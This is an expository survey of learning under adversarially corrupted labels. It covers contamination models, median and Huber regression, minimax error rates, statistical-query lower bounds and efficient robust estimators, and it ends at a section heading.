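# Learning from adversarially corrupted labels: the smallest possible error and the efficient estimators that approach it

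## What the adversary may change, and how the damage is measured

In supervised learning, a program uses examples, each pairing an input with a label, to learn a rule for labelling new inputs. The input might be a patient's measurements and the label a diagnosis, or the input might be two chatbot answers and the label the one a reader preferred. Labels are often wrong. If the mistakes are random and cancel out, collecting more examples corrects for them. The theory of adversarial corruption instead assumes that an adversary who knows the learning method picks false labels to do the most harm, but controls at most a fraction ε of the examples. We call ε the corruption fraction and α = 1 − ε the clean share. A guarantee against this adversary is useful even without a real saboteur, because it also covers careless annotators and broken sensors, as long as they corrupt no more than a fraction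 ε of the data.

Statisticians studied the problem first. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) traces it to work on outliers by Peter Huber, John Tukey and Frank Anscombe more than fifty years ago. In computer science, Leslie Valiant defined the standard model of learning from examples in 1984 and added an adversary a year later, according to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026). Researchers in both fields study how much accuracy even a learner with unlimited computing power must lose to corruption, and how close a practical algorithm can come to that limit.

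### Two learning problems

In linear regression, the input x is a list of d numbers and the label y is a real number. Clean data follow y = ⟨β, x⟩ + z, where β is an unknown list of d coefficients, ⟨β, x⟩ is the sum of each coefficient times the matching coordinate of x, and z is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) study the simplest version, where the coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussians and z is also Gaussian.

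Some results do not assume a true β. In *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018) seek only a linear function that predicts nearly as well as the best linear function, whatever the relation between x and y. They assume that the inputs satisfy certifiable hypercontractivity, a bound on higher moments, and show that without any assumption about the inputs, an adversary who can alter both inputs and labels defeats every method.

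In binary classification, each label is +1 or −1. A true classifier c* labels the clean examples, and the learner knows only that c* belongs to a given class. The usual example is the class of halfspaces, which label an input by which side of a hyperplane it lies on. The VC dimension V measures how rich a class is, as the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For halfspaces in the plane, V = 3, because straight lines can produce all eight labelings of three points that form a triangle, but no set of four points can be labeled in all sixteen ways.

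### Measures of error

One measure of damage in regression is the distance ‖β̂ − β‖ between the estimated and true coefficients. Another is prediction error, the expected squared difference between the prediction and the label on a fresh, clean example. In the linear model, prediction error is the sum of the noise variance σ², which no rule can avoid, and (β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. For standard Gaussian inputs, Σ is the identity and the second term is the squared distance, so the two measures agree. They can differ greatly when an input barely varies. If one input has standard deviation 0.01 and is uncorrelated with the others, an error of 5 in its coefficient makes the distance at least 5 but adds only 0.0025 to the prediction error.

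For classification, the error of a classifier h is the probability that h(x) ≠ c*(x) on a fresh input, where c* is the true classifier. Some papers compare h with the corrupted labels instead, and Blanc points out that this choice changes the answer. The classifier h that best fits the corrupted data has error about ε against the corrupted labels, which is close to the best possible. Its error against c* can reach 2ε, because h and c* may each disagree with a different ε fraction of the labels. Anyone who wants correct labels, rather than predictions of future corrupted ones, needs the comparison with c*.

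### Adversaries, from weak to strong

An oblivious adversary chooses its errors without looking at the inputs. An example is a fault that corrupts records regardless of their content. Diakonikolas and colleagues distinguish two forms. In both, the adversary chooses a distribution Q, which is the same for every x, and corrupts each label with probability ε. In the first form, it replaces only the ordinary noise z with a draw from Q, so the label still includes the true value ⟨β, x⟩. In the second, it replaces the whole label with a draw from Q.

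An adaptive adversary sees the input before it chooses the false label. Suppose first that it corrupts labels at a fixed rate, so that at every input x the label is uncorrupted with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from an arbitrary distribution Qₓ that may depend on x. Such an adversary can make the slope look steeper by pushing labels up where x is positive and down where x is negative, but it controls at most a fraction ε of the labels at any one input.

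Without that last restriction, the adversary has a total budget, so the corruption rate may vary from input to input as long as it averages ε. Suppose the input is one-dimensional and standard Gaussian, and ε = 0.1. About a tenth of inputs lie further than 1.645 from zero, so the adversary can falsify all of their labels and no others. Those examples are the most informative about the slope. A slightly stronger adversary may change any εn of the n labels after seeing everything, including the noise.

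In binary classification, label corruption with a total budget is called agnostic noise or nasty classification noise. Under agnostic noise, the adversary commits in advance to a function f, possibly random, that differs from c* with probability at most ε, and f labels all the data. Under nasty classification noise, the adversary sees the sample first and then flips about εn labels. According to Blanc, the two models are equivalent up to polynomial factors in sample size and running time.

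In all of these models, the learner has no information about which examples the adversary corrupted. Chaudhuri and colleagues study a setting where the learner knows each example's probability of corruption, which can vary between examples. They found that a learner estimating the mean of a bounded distribution loses at most a constant factor if it discards every example above a certain corruption probability and averages the rest.

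The strongest adversaries corrupt inputs and labels together. In Huber's model, the data come from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the clean distribution and Q is any distribution over input-label pairs. One fabricated pair, with an input far from all the others and an extreme label, can tilt a least-squares line by any amount. The counterpart in classification is malicious noise, in which examples arrive one at a time and each time, with probability ε, the adversary may substitute any pair.

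A nasty adversary sees the complete clean sample before it decides which examples to replace, again about εn of them. *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* uses essentially this adversary for real-valued labels, and statisticians call it strong contamination. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that nasty noise is, by definition, at least as hard as malicious noise at the same rate. The nasty adversary's extra power comes from choosing which honest examples to replace. It can remove exactly those that would have revealed the corruption, whereas a malicious adversary overwrites a random selection.

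Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the fixed-rate adaptive adversary is a special case of both the total-budget adversary and Huber's, but neither of those two contains the other. A total-budget adversary can corrupt all the honest labels in some region, which is impossible in Huber's model because a share 1 − ε of the clean distribution survives everywhere. Huber's adversary can invent inputs, which the total-budget adversary cannot do. Both are special cases of a looser model in which the data may come from any distribution within total variation distance ε of the clean one. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* proves this for the total budget, and *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) uses the corresponding fact for Huber's mixtures.

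### The two-point argument

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It also determines when an adversary can make two different true distributions look the same.

Let P₁ and P₂ be two candidate clean distributions with densities p₁ and p₂, and suppose TV(P₁, P₂) = ε/(1 − ε). If P₁ is the truth, Huber's adversary puts its outliers where p₂ is larger than p₁:

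q₁ = ((1 − ε)/ε) · (max(p₁, p₂) − p₁).

The density q₁ is never negative, and since the area under max(p₁, p₂) is 1 + TV, it integrates to ((1 − ε)/ε) · TV = 1, as a density must. The learner then sees data with density (1 − ε)p₁ + εq₁ = (1 − ε)max(p₁, p₂). If P₂ is the true distribution, the adversary swaps the roles of p₁ and p₂, and the data have the same density. If the two distributions are closer than ε/(1 − ε), the adversary needs only part of its share of the data and fills the rest with draws from the true distribution.

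Suppose the parameters behind P₁ and P₂ are a distance Δ apart. Any estimate is at least Δ/2 from one of them. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so the estimate does too, and in at least one case its error is at least Δ/2 with probability at least one half. This holds for any sample size n.

Two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means Δ apart have TV = 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At ε = 0.1 the threshold is 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111, so Φ(Δ/2σ) ≈ 0.556 and Δ ≈ 0.28σ. No estimator can tell means that close apart, so an error of about 0.14σ in the estimated mean, half the distance between them, is unavoidable. If heights in a population have a standard deviation of 7 cm, corrupting a tenth of the data makes an error of about 1 cm in the average unavoidable, however large the sample. The unavoidable error rises to 0.32σ at ε = 0.2 and 0.97σ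 at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5 the threshold reaches 1, so no two distributions can be told apart and the error has no bound.

The ordinary median attains this limit. The adversary biases it most by sending every outlier far to one side, say the right. With unlimited data, the median then settles at a distance b from the true mean, where (1 − ε)Φ(b/σ) = 1/2. At ε = 0.1, b ≈ 0.14σ, which equals the lower bound. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, credit Huber's 1964 paper with the general result that the median has the smallest worst-case bias among location estimators that shift along with the data.

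The unavoidable error grows with ε at a rate that depends on what the learner knows about the clean distribution. It is of order ε for Gaussians, according to *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025), but of order √ε if the learner knows only that the variance is finite. At ε = 0.01, these are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. Heavy tails make corruption harder to detect, because an extreme value might well be clean.

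*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) turns the argument into a general lower bound. Under Huber corruption, no estimator can guarantee an error of smaller order than the modulus of continuity, which is the largest distance between two parameters whose distributions lie within ε/(1 − ε) of each other. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs, this gives an unavoidable error of order σε. Clean inputs make the adversary's task harder, because it must hide the difference between two slopes at each input separately, and the two slopes predict very different labels at large inputs.

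### Rates, losses and convexity

The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee, ignoring constant factors and computing time. The worst case is taken over both the true parameter and the adversary. The error bound must hold with high probability rather than on average, because there is a tiny probability that the adversary can corrupt every example. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that this alone makes the expected error infinite if the unknown mean can be anything. For the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian with identity covariance, the minimax squared error is of order d/n or ε², whichever is larger. Chen and colleagues show that Tukey's median achieves this rate for ε below 1/5. Tukey's median is the deepest point of the data cloud, meaning that any halfspace containing it also contains a large share of the data. Taking the median of each coordinate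 separately is much easier, but its squared error is of order d/n or dε², whichever is larger. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, outliers start to dominate the error of Tukey's median when there are on the order of 1,000 of them, and the error of the coordinatewise median when there are only about 100.

An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero as n grows. The two-point argument shows that no estimator of the Gaussian mean is consistent under Huber corruption with a fixed ε. Consistency there requires the fraction ε of outliers to go to zero as n grows, though some weaker adversaries permit consistency at a constant ε.

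Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing the hypothesis with the smallest average loss on the training data. With squared loss this is least squares, and a single extreme label can change the result by an arbitrary amount. With binary labels the loss counts mistakes, so a single example can change the count by at most one. On the order of V/ξ² examples are enough for every classifier's mistake rate on the sample to lie within ξ of its rate in the distribution that produced the data, so ξ is the part of the error that more data can remove. Blanc separates the number of examples needed from the work of finding the minimizer by assuming an ERM oracle, a subroutine that returns the best-fitting classifier, and counting how often an algorithm calls it.

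Convexity largely determines whether the minimization is practical. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. When small steps can no longer reduce a convex loss, the search has found a global minimum. Median regression, which minimizes the sum of absolute residuals, is convex, and linear programming solves it. The count of misclassified examples is not convex. The obvious approach to regression with outliers, searching for the large subset of examples that some linear function fits best, is not convex either. Klivans and colleagues formulate this search as an optimization problem and note that it is NP-hard in general. Much of the work on efficient algorithms consists of replacing problems like these with convex ones and determining how much accuracy is lost.

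### Evidence that a problem is hard to compute

An information-computation gap is a difference between what unlimited computing can achieve and what known or plausible polynomial-time algorithms achieve. A slow optimal estimator does not establish such a gap. For example, maximizing regression depth, the regression counterpart of Tukey's median, attains the optimal rate under Huber corruption but is infeasible in high dimensions. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that polynomial-time algorithms still match or nearly match this rate when the input covariance is known. A gap does appear when the covariance is unknown.

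Proving outright that there is a gap would require showing that no fast algorithm exists, which for problems of this kind would also prove P ≠ NP. Researchers therefore prove lower bounds for restricted but broad families of algorithms. One such family is given by the statistical query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced. An SQ algorithm submits a function q with values between −1 and 1 to an oracle, which returns some number within a tolerance τ of the true average of q. The algorithm never sees the examples themselves. About 1/τ² real examples are enough to answer one query, so the tolerance stands in for sample size, and the number of queries stands in for running time. Gradient descent fits the model because each step needs only an average gradient, and most other methods that minimize an average loss fit it too.

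An SQ lower bound typically shows that any SQ algorithm, to reach a given accuracy, must either make exponentially many queries or use a tolerance so small that the matching sample would be impractically large. The bound relies on no unproved assumption, but it is only evidence about other algorithms, because a method that works with individual examples can exploit exact structure that is lost in averages. For example, suppose the label records whether the sum of some unknown subset of the input bits is odd. SQ algorithms cannot find the subset efficiently, but Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds it quickly from clean examples. Gaussian elimination fails once even a small share of the labels is wrong, which is one reason to take SQ bounds seriously for noisy data.

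*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* supplements its SQ bound with a bound against tests that compute a low-degree polynomial of the data. The second bound rules out additional algorithms, but it follows from the same construction through a known link between the two frameworks, so it should not count as independent evidence.

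## Huber and median regression when a small share of labels is adversarial

For ten examples with inputs x = 1, 2, …, 10 and labels y = 2x, least squares fits a line through the origin with slope Σxy/Σx² = 2. If an adversary changes the label at x = 10 from 20 to −80, Σxy drops from 770 to −230 while Σx² stays at 385, and the slope falls to about −0.6. Median regression, which minimizes Σ|y − bx| over the slope b, still returns exactly 2.

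For a positive input, |y − bx| equals x·|y/x − b|, so the best b is a weighted median of the ratios y/x, in which each example has weight x. Nine of the ratios equal 2, and their weights add up to 45. The false ratio is −8 and has weight 10. Making the false label more extreme does not change b, because a weighted median depends only on how much weight lies on each side of it. The adversary could falsify the labels at x = 8, 9 and 10, a weight of 27 out of 55, without moving the line. Any fourth false label would give the false labels more than half the total weight, which is enough to move it.

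Suppose the adversary can also change the input, and moves the false example from x = 10, y = −80 to x = 100, y = −800. The ratio is still −8, but the example's weight is now 100 against 45 for the rest, so median regression returns −8. The absolute loss limits a label's influence on the fit, but that influence is still multiplied by the input. This is why convex losses can tolerate corrupted labels but fail on corrupted inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues give the same construction for Gaussian data. If a share ε of the examples sits at one distant point on a very steep line, the error of median regression is unbounded, however small ε is. This section assumes clean inputs, and a later one describes the more complex methods needed to handle corrupted inputs efficiently.

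### The Huber loss and its hidden outlier variables

Median regression uses only the sign of each residual, and this wastes information when the data are clean. With Gaussian noise it needs about 1.6 times as many examples as least squares for the same accuracy. In 1964 Peter Huber proposed a compromise, which treats small residuals as least squares does and large ones as median regression does. For a residual r and a threshold γ > 0, the Huber loss is

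ℓ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ γ, and ℓ(r) = γ|r| − γ²/2 if |r| > γ.

The derivative of the Huber loss is the residual r, cut off at γ and −γ. Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance* that the Huber loss approaches the squared loss when γ is very large and, after rescaling, the absolute loss when γ is close to zero.

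In the ten-point example with the false label −80 and γ = 1, the false example adds 10 · 1 to the derivative of the total loss with respect to the slope b. This is its input times the largest possible derivative of the Huber loss. The nine correctly labeled examples add −(2 − b) · 285, where 285 is the sum of their squared inputs. The total is zero at b ≈ 1.965, so Huber regression slightly underestimates the true slope of 2, which median regression recovered exactly. The Huber estimate would be the same if the false label were −80,000 instead of −80.

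The same estimator has a second description, in which the learner tries to repair the labels. Give every example its own extra unknown θᵢ, meant to absorb a gross error in its label, and minimize

½ Σ (yᵢ − ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ − θᵢ)² + γ Σ |θᵢ|

over β and all the θᵢ together. Without the second sum the problem would be pointless, since the θᵢ could explain every label perfectly. The penalty on absolute values, called an ℓ1 penalty, makes each nonzero θᵢ costly and leaves most of them at exactly zero.

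Minimizing over the θᵢ turns this problem into Huber regression in β alone. For fixed β, let r = yᵢ − ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ be one residual. The best θᵢ minimizes ½(r − θᵢ)² + γ|θᵢ|. If |r| ≤ γ, the minimizer is θᵢ = 0 and the minimum is r²/2. If r > γ, setting the derivative −(r − θᵢ) + γ to zero gives θᵢ = r − γ, and the minimum is γ²/2 + γ(r − γ) = γr − γ²/2. By symmetry, the minimum is γ|r| − γ²/2 when r < −γ. These minima are the two branches of the Huber loss.

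In the example, the false label has a residual of about −99.65, so θ ≈ −98.65. Subtracting θ from the label of −80 gives about 18.65, close to the true value of 20. The equivalence is also useful in practice because the problem with the θᵢ is an ℓ1-penalized least-squares problem (the Lasso) with n additional input columns, which standard software can solve.

### Why the error is at most of order σ(√(d/n) + ε)

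Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian, the noise is Gaussian, and an adaptive adversary corrupts labels at the fixed rate ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that median regression then satisfies, with high probability,

‖β̂ − β‖ ≤ Cσ(√(d/n) + ε),

where C is a constant, as long as √(d/n) + ε is small enough. The first term is the usual price of a finite sample, and the second is of the same order as the unavoidable error under Huber's model.

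The proof compares two forces. Move away from the true β a distance r in some direction u, a vector of length 1, and ask whether the average loss is still rising. If it rises at distance r in every direction, convexity implies that it keeps rising further out, so the minimizer lies within r of β. The rate of change of the loss at that point is the average over all examples of

⟨x, u⟩ · sign(r⟨x, u⟩ − z),

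where z = y − ⟨β, x⟩ is the error in the label, whether it comes from noise or from the adversary.

The adversary picks the sign for each corrupted label, but it cannot make this term smaller than −|⟨x, u⟩|. Because ⟨x, u⟩ is a standard Gaussian, |⟨x, u⟩| averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.8, so the corrupted labels together lower the rate of change by at most about 0.8ε.

For clean labels, positive and negative signs cancel on average at r = 0. At a distance r, the cancellation fails for examples whose noise lies between 0 and r⟨x, u⟩, a share proportional to r/σ. The expected contribution of a clean example is √(2/π) · r/√(r² + σ²), or about 0.8r/σ when r is small. This contribution grows with r because the expected loss is curved, and it pulls the estimate back toward β.

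A finite sample adds random fluctuations, which must be small in all directions at once. Checking a net of at most 6^d directions is enough, and since the logarithm of 6^d is proportional to d, the fluctuations are at most of order √(d/n). Diakonikolas and colleagues bound differences of the loss instead of derivatives, which makes this step easier. The loss therefore rises outward once (1 − ε) · 0.8r/σ exceeds 0.8ε plus a multiple of √(d/n), and solving for r gives the bound.

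With unlimited data, the balance can be solved exactly, and the largest possible error is σε/√(1 − 2ε). This error is 0.11σ at ε = 0.1 and 0.89σ at ε = 0.4, and it grows without limit as ε approaches one half. The adversary causes it by choosing a direction u and sending its labels toward plus infinity where ⟨x, u⟩ is positive and toward minus infinity where ⟨x, u⟩ is negative.

The argument requires the noise to put enough probability near zero, because that determines how quickly the pull back toward the true β grows as the estimate moves away from it. If the noise were always either +σ or −σ, a small error in β would flip the signs of almost no residuals, and an adversary with only ε = 0.01 could push the estimate about 0.33σ away instead of 0.01σ.

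The average size of ⟨x, u⟩ among corrupted examples stays at 0.8 because the inputs are clean and because the fixed corruption rate stops the adversary from concentrating on large ones. In one dimension, the total-budget adversary with ε = 0.1 can falsify every label with |x| > 1.645. The combined pull of these labels on the slope is 0.21 instead of 0.08, and the clean labels that would have counteracted it most are gone. The slope error grows from 0.11σ to about 0.49σ. For small ε, such an adversary increases the error of median regression by a factor of order √log(1/ε).

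### Many inputs, few of which matter

When d is larger than n, the term √(d/n) makes the bound useless. Statisticians then often assume that β is sparse, with only s nonzero coefficients, and add an ℓ1 penalty on β as well. *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator* (Dalalyan and Thompson, 2019) examines whether Huber regression with this penalty attains the optimal rate when an adversary may replace any εn labels.

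Earlier results suggested that the answer would be negative. When inputs are corrupted too, no combination of a convex loss and a convex penalty can reliably identify the nonzero coefficients. The coordinatewise median also minimizes a convex loss, and it falls short of the optimal rate for estimating a Gaussian mean. The best known bound for the penalized Huber estimator had an outlier term of order σ√ε instead of σε.

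Dalalyan and Thompson showed that the proof, and not the estimator, was to blame. For Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ, scaled so that no coordinate has variance above 1, their bound on the root-mean-square prediction error, leaving out the noise in the new label, is

Cσ(√(s log(d/δ)/(nκ²)) + ε log(n/δ)),

with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The number κ measures how far the relevant inputs are from being redundant, and it equals 1 when the inputs are independent with variance 1. Apart from constants and logarithms, this is the optimal rate.

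Dalalyan and Thompson's improvement starts from the description with outlier variables. The standard analysis of the Lasso treats β and the vector θ of outlier variables as a single sparse unknown with s + εn nonzero entries, and bounds the error in both. Its squared error contains a term proportional to ε, which gives the √ε in the error. But only β needs to be estimated accurately. Dalalyan and Thompson therefore use the standard analysis only to get a rough bound on the error in θ, and then examine the conditions that β̂ alone must satisfy at the minimum. Errors in θ affect these conditions only through their correlation with the inputs. Gaussian inputs are nearly uncorrelated with any vector that has few large entries, so a poor estimate of θ adds little error to β̂.

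They call this property incoherence. Without it, a wrong label can be impossible to distinguish from an unusual coefficient. Suppose that each example has its own coefficient, which affects no other example. Then we can recover only the sum of the coefficient and the error in the label, even if there is no noise.

The logarithms are large enough to matter. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, log(n/δ) is about 12, and the theorem's Huber threshold of σ√(8 log(n/δ)) is nearly 10σ. Clean noise almost never exceeds this threshold, but a corrupted label can influence the fit as much as a residual of nearly 10σ would. The theorem also requires ε log n to stay below a constant, so the share of corrupted labels it allows shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Since the adversary may choose which examples to corrupt after seeing the inputs, the calculation with |x| > 1.645 suggests that some of the logarithmic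 loss is real.

Dalalyan and Thompson say their constants are too large to be of practical relevance, and they add a simulation to supplement the theorem. They used 1,000 examples, 100 inputs and 5, 15 or 25 nonzero coefficients, and raised the corrupted share ε from 0 to 25%. The root-mean-square error over 200 repetitions grew linearly with ε, as the theorem predicts. But the simulation added the same fixed error to every corrupted label, which is a much milder attack than the theorem allows.

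They also sketch what happens if the inputs are corrupted and the learner first discards every example with an implausibly large coordinate. This step would have removed the point at x = 100 in the opening example. The resulting bound is useful only when the number of corrupted examples is below about √n, which is 1% of a sample of 10,000.

### Other convex losses and heavy-tailed noise

The argument with two forces made little use of the particular loss or of linearity. Chinot (2019), in *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems*, turned it into a general theorem. Suppose that the loss is convex and L-Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds L, and that the learner chooses from a convex class of functions. If r_n is the error that the method would have on clean data, then its error with a share ε of corrupted labels is at most of order

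r_n + ALε.

The error here is the root-mean-square distance between the learned function and f*, the function in the class with the smallest expected loss on clean data. L limits the influence of a corrupted label, and is 1 for the absolute loss and γ for the Huber loss.

The constant A comes from the local Bernstein condition, which plays the role of the spring. It requires that every function f in the class at distance r from f* satisfy

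r² ≤ A · (expected loss of f − expected loss of f*),

where r is the error that the theorem promises. A function that is far from f* must therefore have a visibly larger loss. For median regression with standard Gaussian inputs and noise, the loss exceeds its minimum by about 0.4r²/σ, so A is about 2.5σ and the corruption term is about 2.5σε. Earlier versions of the condition had to hold for every function in the class. Chinot needs it only at the one distance r, and convexity takes care of everything further away.

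The theorem covers noise with heavy tails. For Huber regression with Gaussian inputs, it only requires that the clean noise be symmetric and fall, with some probability α, inside an interval slightly narrower than the one from −γ to γ. The size of the noise outside that interval doesn't matter, because the Huber loss treats a large error from clean noise the same way as one from a corrupted label. Chinot's example is Cauchy noise, which has neither a mean nor a variance. Least squares fails on such data even without an adversary. Huber regression with γ ≈ 0.83 has an error of order √(d/n) + ε when the inputs are standard Gaussian and the noise is standard Cauchy.

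The corruption term in this bound has no logarithm, but Chinot's adversary is also weaker. He assumes that the uncorrupted examples are still an independent sample from the clean distribution. The adversary may choose false labels with full knowledge of the data, but it cannot select which examples to corrupt by looking at their inputs. The theorem allows up to half of the labels to be false. In the Huber case, however, the Bernstein condition holds only if the error bound is well below γ. The bound grows with ε, so ε must stay below some smaller constant. Chinot also claimed that no method can improve on this rate when only labels are corrupted, but his proof contains an error, which the next section discusses.

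Practitioners usually choose γ and the strength of any penalty by checking predictions on held-out data, which can go wrong if the held-out labels are corrupted too. Vilucchio and colleagues analyzed a case with no adversary, in which a share ε of the labels is noise unrelated to the input. They computed the exact error of penalized regression when n and d are both large and in a fixed ratio. With settings tuned on equally corrupted data, the Huber and absolute losses can give biased estimates of β even as n/d grows without limit.

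The estimated coefficients have the right direction but the wrong scale. The average label in this model is (1 − ε)⟨β, x⟩, so the coefficients that best predict corrupted labels are (1 − ε)β. Using a clean held-out set removes the bias.

### Inputs that follow no fixed distribution

The results so far assume that the inputs are Gaussian or at least well spread out. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. The inputs can be any vectors, as long as the true predictions ⟨β, x⟩ lie between −R and R. Each label is selected for corruption with probability ε, and an adversary with full knowledge of the data then chooses the values of the selected labels. Error is the mean squared difference between the learned and true predictions. No method can guarantee an error below order ε²σ², and the question is whether the error must also depend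 on R, which may be far larger than σ.

Chen and colleagues prove that for any convex loss of the residual, there is a distribution of inputs on which minimizing the loss gives an error of at least order ε³σR. More data does not remove this error, because the bound applies to the minimizer of the expected loss.

Their construction has a one-dimensional input x and σ = 1. Nearly all examples have x = 1, and a tiny share ε/(10R) have x = −R. The true slope is 0. The adversary corrupts only labels at x = 1 and sets them to R + 1. These labels push the slope up with a force of ε times the steepness of the loss at a residual of about R. The examples at x = −R push it back down. Each one's force is multiplied by R, but they are so rare that their total force is at most ε/10 times the same steepness. The slope therefore ends up at a distance of order ε from 0. At x = −R the prediction is then off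 by order εR, so these examples add order ε³R to the mean squared error. If the loss is asymmetric, the adversary may have to use the label −R − 1 instead.

With ε = 0.1 and R = 1,000, one example in 100,000 has x = −1,000, and median regression returns a slope of about 0.126. Its predictions for these rare inputs are off by 126, and its mean squared error is about 0.17, compared with ε²σ² = 0.01. With R = 1,000,000, the slope is the same but the mean squared error is about 158. Yet the data contain enough information for a much more accurate estimate, because a single honest label at x = −1,000 determines the slope to within about 0.001.

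The Gaussian results still hold because the absolute loss depends on the average size of prediction errors, which for Gaussian inputs is always 0.8 times their root-mean-square size. In the construction, the root-mean-square size can be arbitrarily many times larger than the average. Chinot's theorem for Huber regression excludes such cases by requiring that a moment of order slightly above two be bounded in terms of the second moment. According to Chen and colleagues, a modified version of his proof works without this requirement, but it gives a bound of order σε only on the average absolute error, which a few very large errors hardly affect.

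Chen and colleagues instead propose returning to least squares, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each example. Their algorithm starts with all coefficients at zero and alternates between two steps until the weighted sum of squared residuals stops falling. With the coefficients fixed, it chooses the weights that minimize this sum, discarding a total weight of only slightly more than εn. With the weights fixed, it fits the coefficients by weighted least squares. Each step is a convex problem, but minimizing over the weights and coefficients jointly is not.

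If the weights had no other restriction, the method could throw out the rare inputs that disagree with a bad fit. An additional constraint prevents this by limiting the discarded examples to about a share ε of the total Σ⟨x, u⟩² in every direction u. In the construction with R = 1,000, the rare inputs make up 10/11 of Σx², so the method can discard at most about 11% of them. Discarding exactly the corrupted examples satisfies the constraint with high probability, because they are a random subset and so carry about a share ε of the total in each direction. The constraint has the form of a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex problem.

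Alternating between two steps like these can get stuck at a point that is not the overall minimum. Chen and colleagues prove that for ε < 1/3 every such stopping point is good enough. The weights there are the best ones for the current coefficients, so they do at least as well as weights that keep exactly the clean examples. The squared residuals of the remaining corrupted examples therefore add up to no more than those of the discarded clean examples. The constraint then limits the prediction error on discarded clean examples to about a share ε of the total, which is too little for a bad fit to be a stopping point.

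The resulting root-mean-square error is of order εσ√log(1/ε), plus terms that vanish as n grows. Only these vanishing terms depend on R, but they can vanish slowly. One is of order ε^(1/4) · R · (log d/n)^(1/4), and it falls to εσ only when n reaches about (R/σ)⁴/ε³, ignoring logarithms. That is 10¹⁵ examples for R = 1,000σ and ε = 0.1, so the guarantee is most relevant when R exceeds σ by a moderate factor.

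At ε = 1/3 the alternating method can fail. If the corrupted third of the labels exactly follows a different linear rule, the weights can keep all of the corrupted examples and only half of the uncorrupted ones, so that equal numbers of the kept examples follow each rule. For ε between 1/3 and 1/2, Chen and colleagues replace the alternating search with a sum-of-squares relaxation.

They also show that random selection of the corrupted examples is essential when the inputs are arbitrary. Suppose that a share 1 − ε of the inputs are 0 and the rest are 1, and that the slope is either R or −R. An adversary who can choose which labels to corrupt can falsify every label at x = 1. The labels at x = 0 contain no information about the slope, so no method can tell the two cases apart, and the mean squared error is at least of order εR². If the corrupted examples are selected at random but the adversary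 can change their inputs as well as their labels, it can have the same effect by turning some of the zeros into ones with false labels.

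## A faster rate when the inputs are clean, and the computational barrier to reaching it

When an adaptive adversary corrupts labels at the fixed rate ε, median regression has an error of order σ(√(d/n) + ε). More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Dalalyan and Thompson and Chinot both presented this rate as optimal for corrupted labels. In April 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the second term can be reduced when the corruption rate is the same at every input. For Gaussian inputs and noise, the minimax rate is

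σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)),

where the constant e ≈ 2.718 only keeps the logarithm from falling below 1. For any small fixed ε, this error goes to zero as n/d grows, so an estimator can be consistent although the adversary controls a constant share of the labels. Nobody knows how to compute such an estimator in high dimension, and there is good evidence that fast algorithms cannot improve on σε by more than a constant factor.

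### One input: keep only the large values

Suppose there is one input and the learner has very many examples at the same value x. The honest labels are centred on βx. If the adversary controls a tenth of the labels, it can shift their median by at most 0.14σ, whatever x is. The learner estimates the slope β by dividing the median by x, so the error is at most 0.14σ/x, which is 0.14σ at x = 1 and 0.035σ at x = 4.

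Most Gaussian inputs are close to zero, where a shifted label distorts the slope estimate most. The one-dimensional estimator of Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore discards every example with |x| below a threshold t and runs median regression on the rest. Robust methods usually discard extreme inputs first. Keeping them is safe here only because the adversary cannot change inputs. In the ten-point example of the previous section, a single false example at x = 100 ruined median regression.

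With high probability, the error of this estimator is at most

C(σ/t)(ε + 1/(√n · e^(−t²/2))).

The factor e^(−t²/2) falls about as fast as the share of examples that remain after the cut. Raising t divides the damage from corruption by a larger number but leaves fewer examples, so the random error eventually grows. The table shows both effects for ε = 0.1. The bias is the largest the adversary can cause with unlimited data, and the standard errors are large-sample approximations under the same attack.

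| Threshold t | Examples kept | Largest bias | Standard error, n = 10,000 | Standard error, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.112σ | 0.014σ | 0.0014σ |
| 1 | 32% | 0.084σ | 0.016σ | 0.0016σ |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.058σ | 0.027σ | 0.0027σ |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.042σ | 0.081σ | 0.0081σ |

With 10,000 examples, a threshold of 3 is too high, because only about 27 examples remain. With a million examples, that threshold is the best of the four. The theorem uses t = √(½ log(nε² + e)), which is 1.5 for the smaller sample and 2.1 for the larger one. This threshold grows without bound, but slowly enough to limit the random error, which gives the minimax rate for d = 1.

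### Many inputs: truncated regression depth

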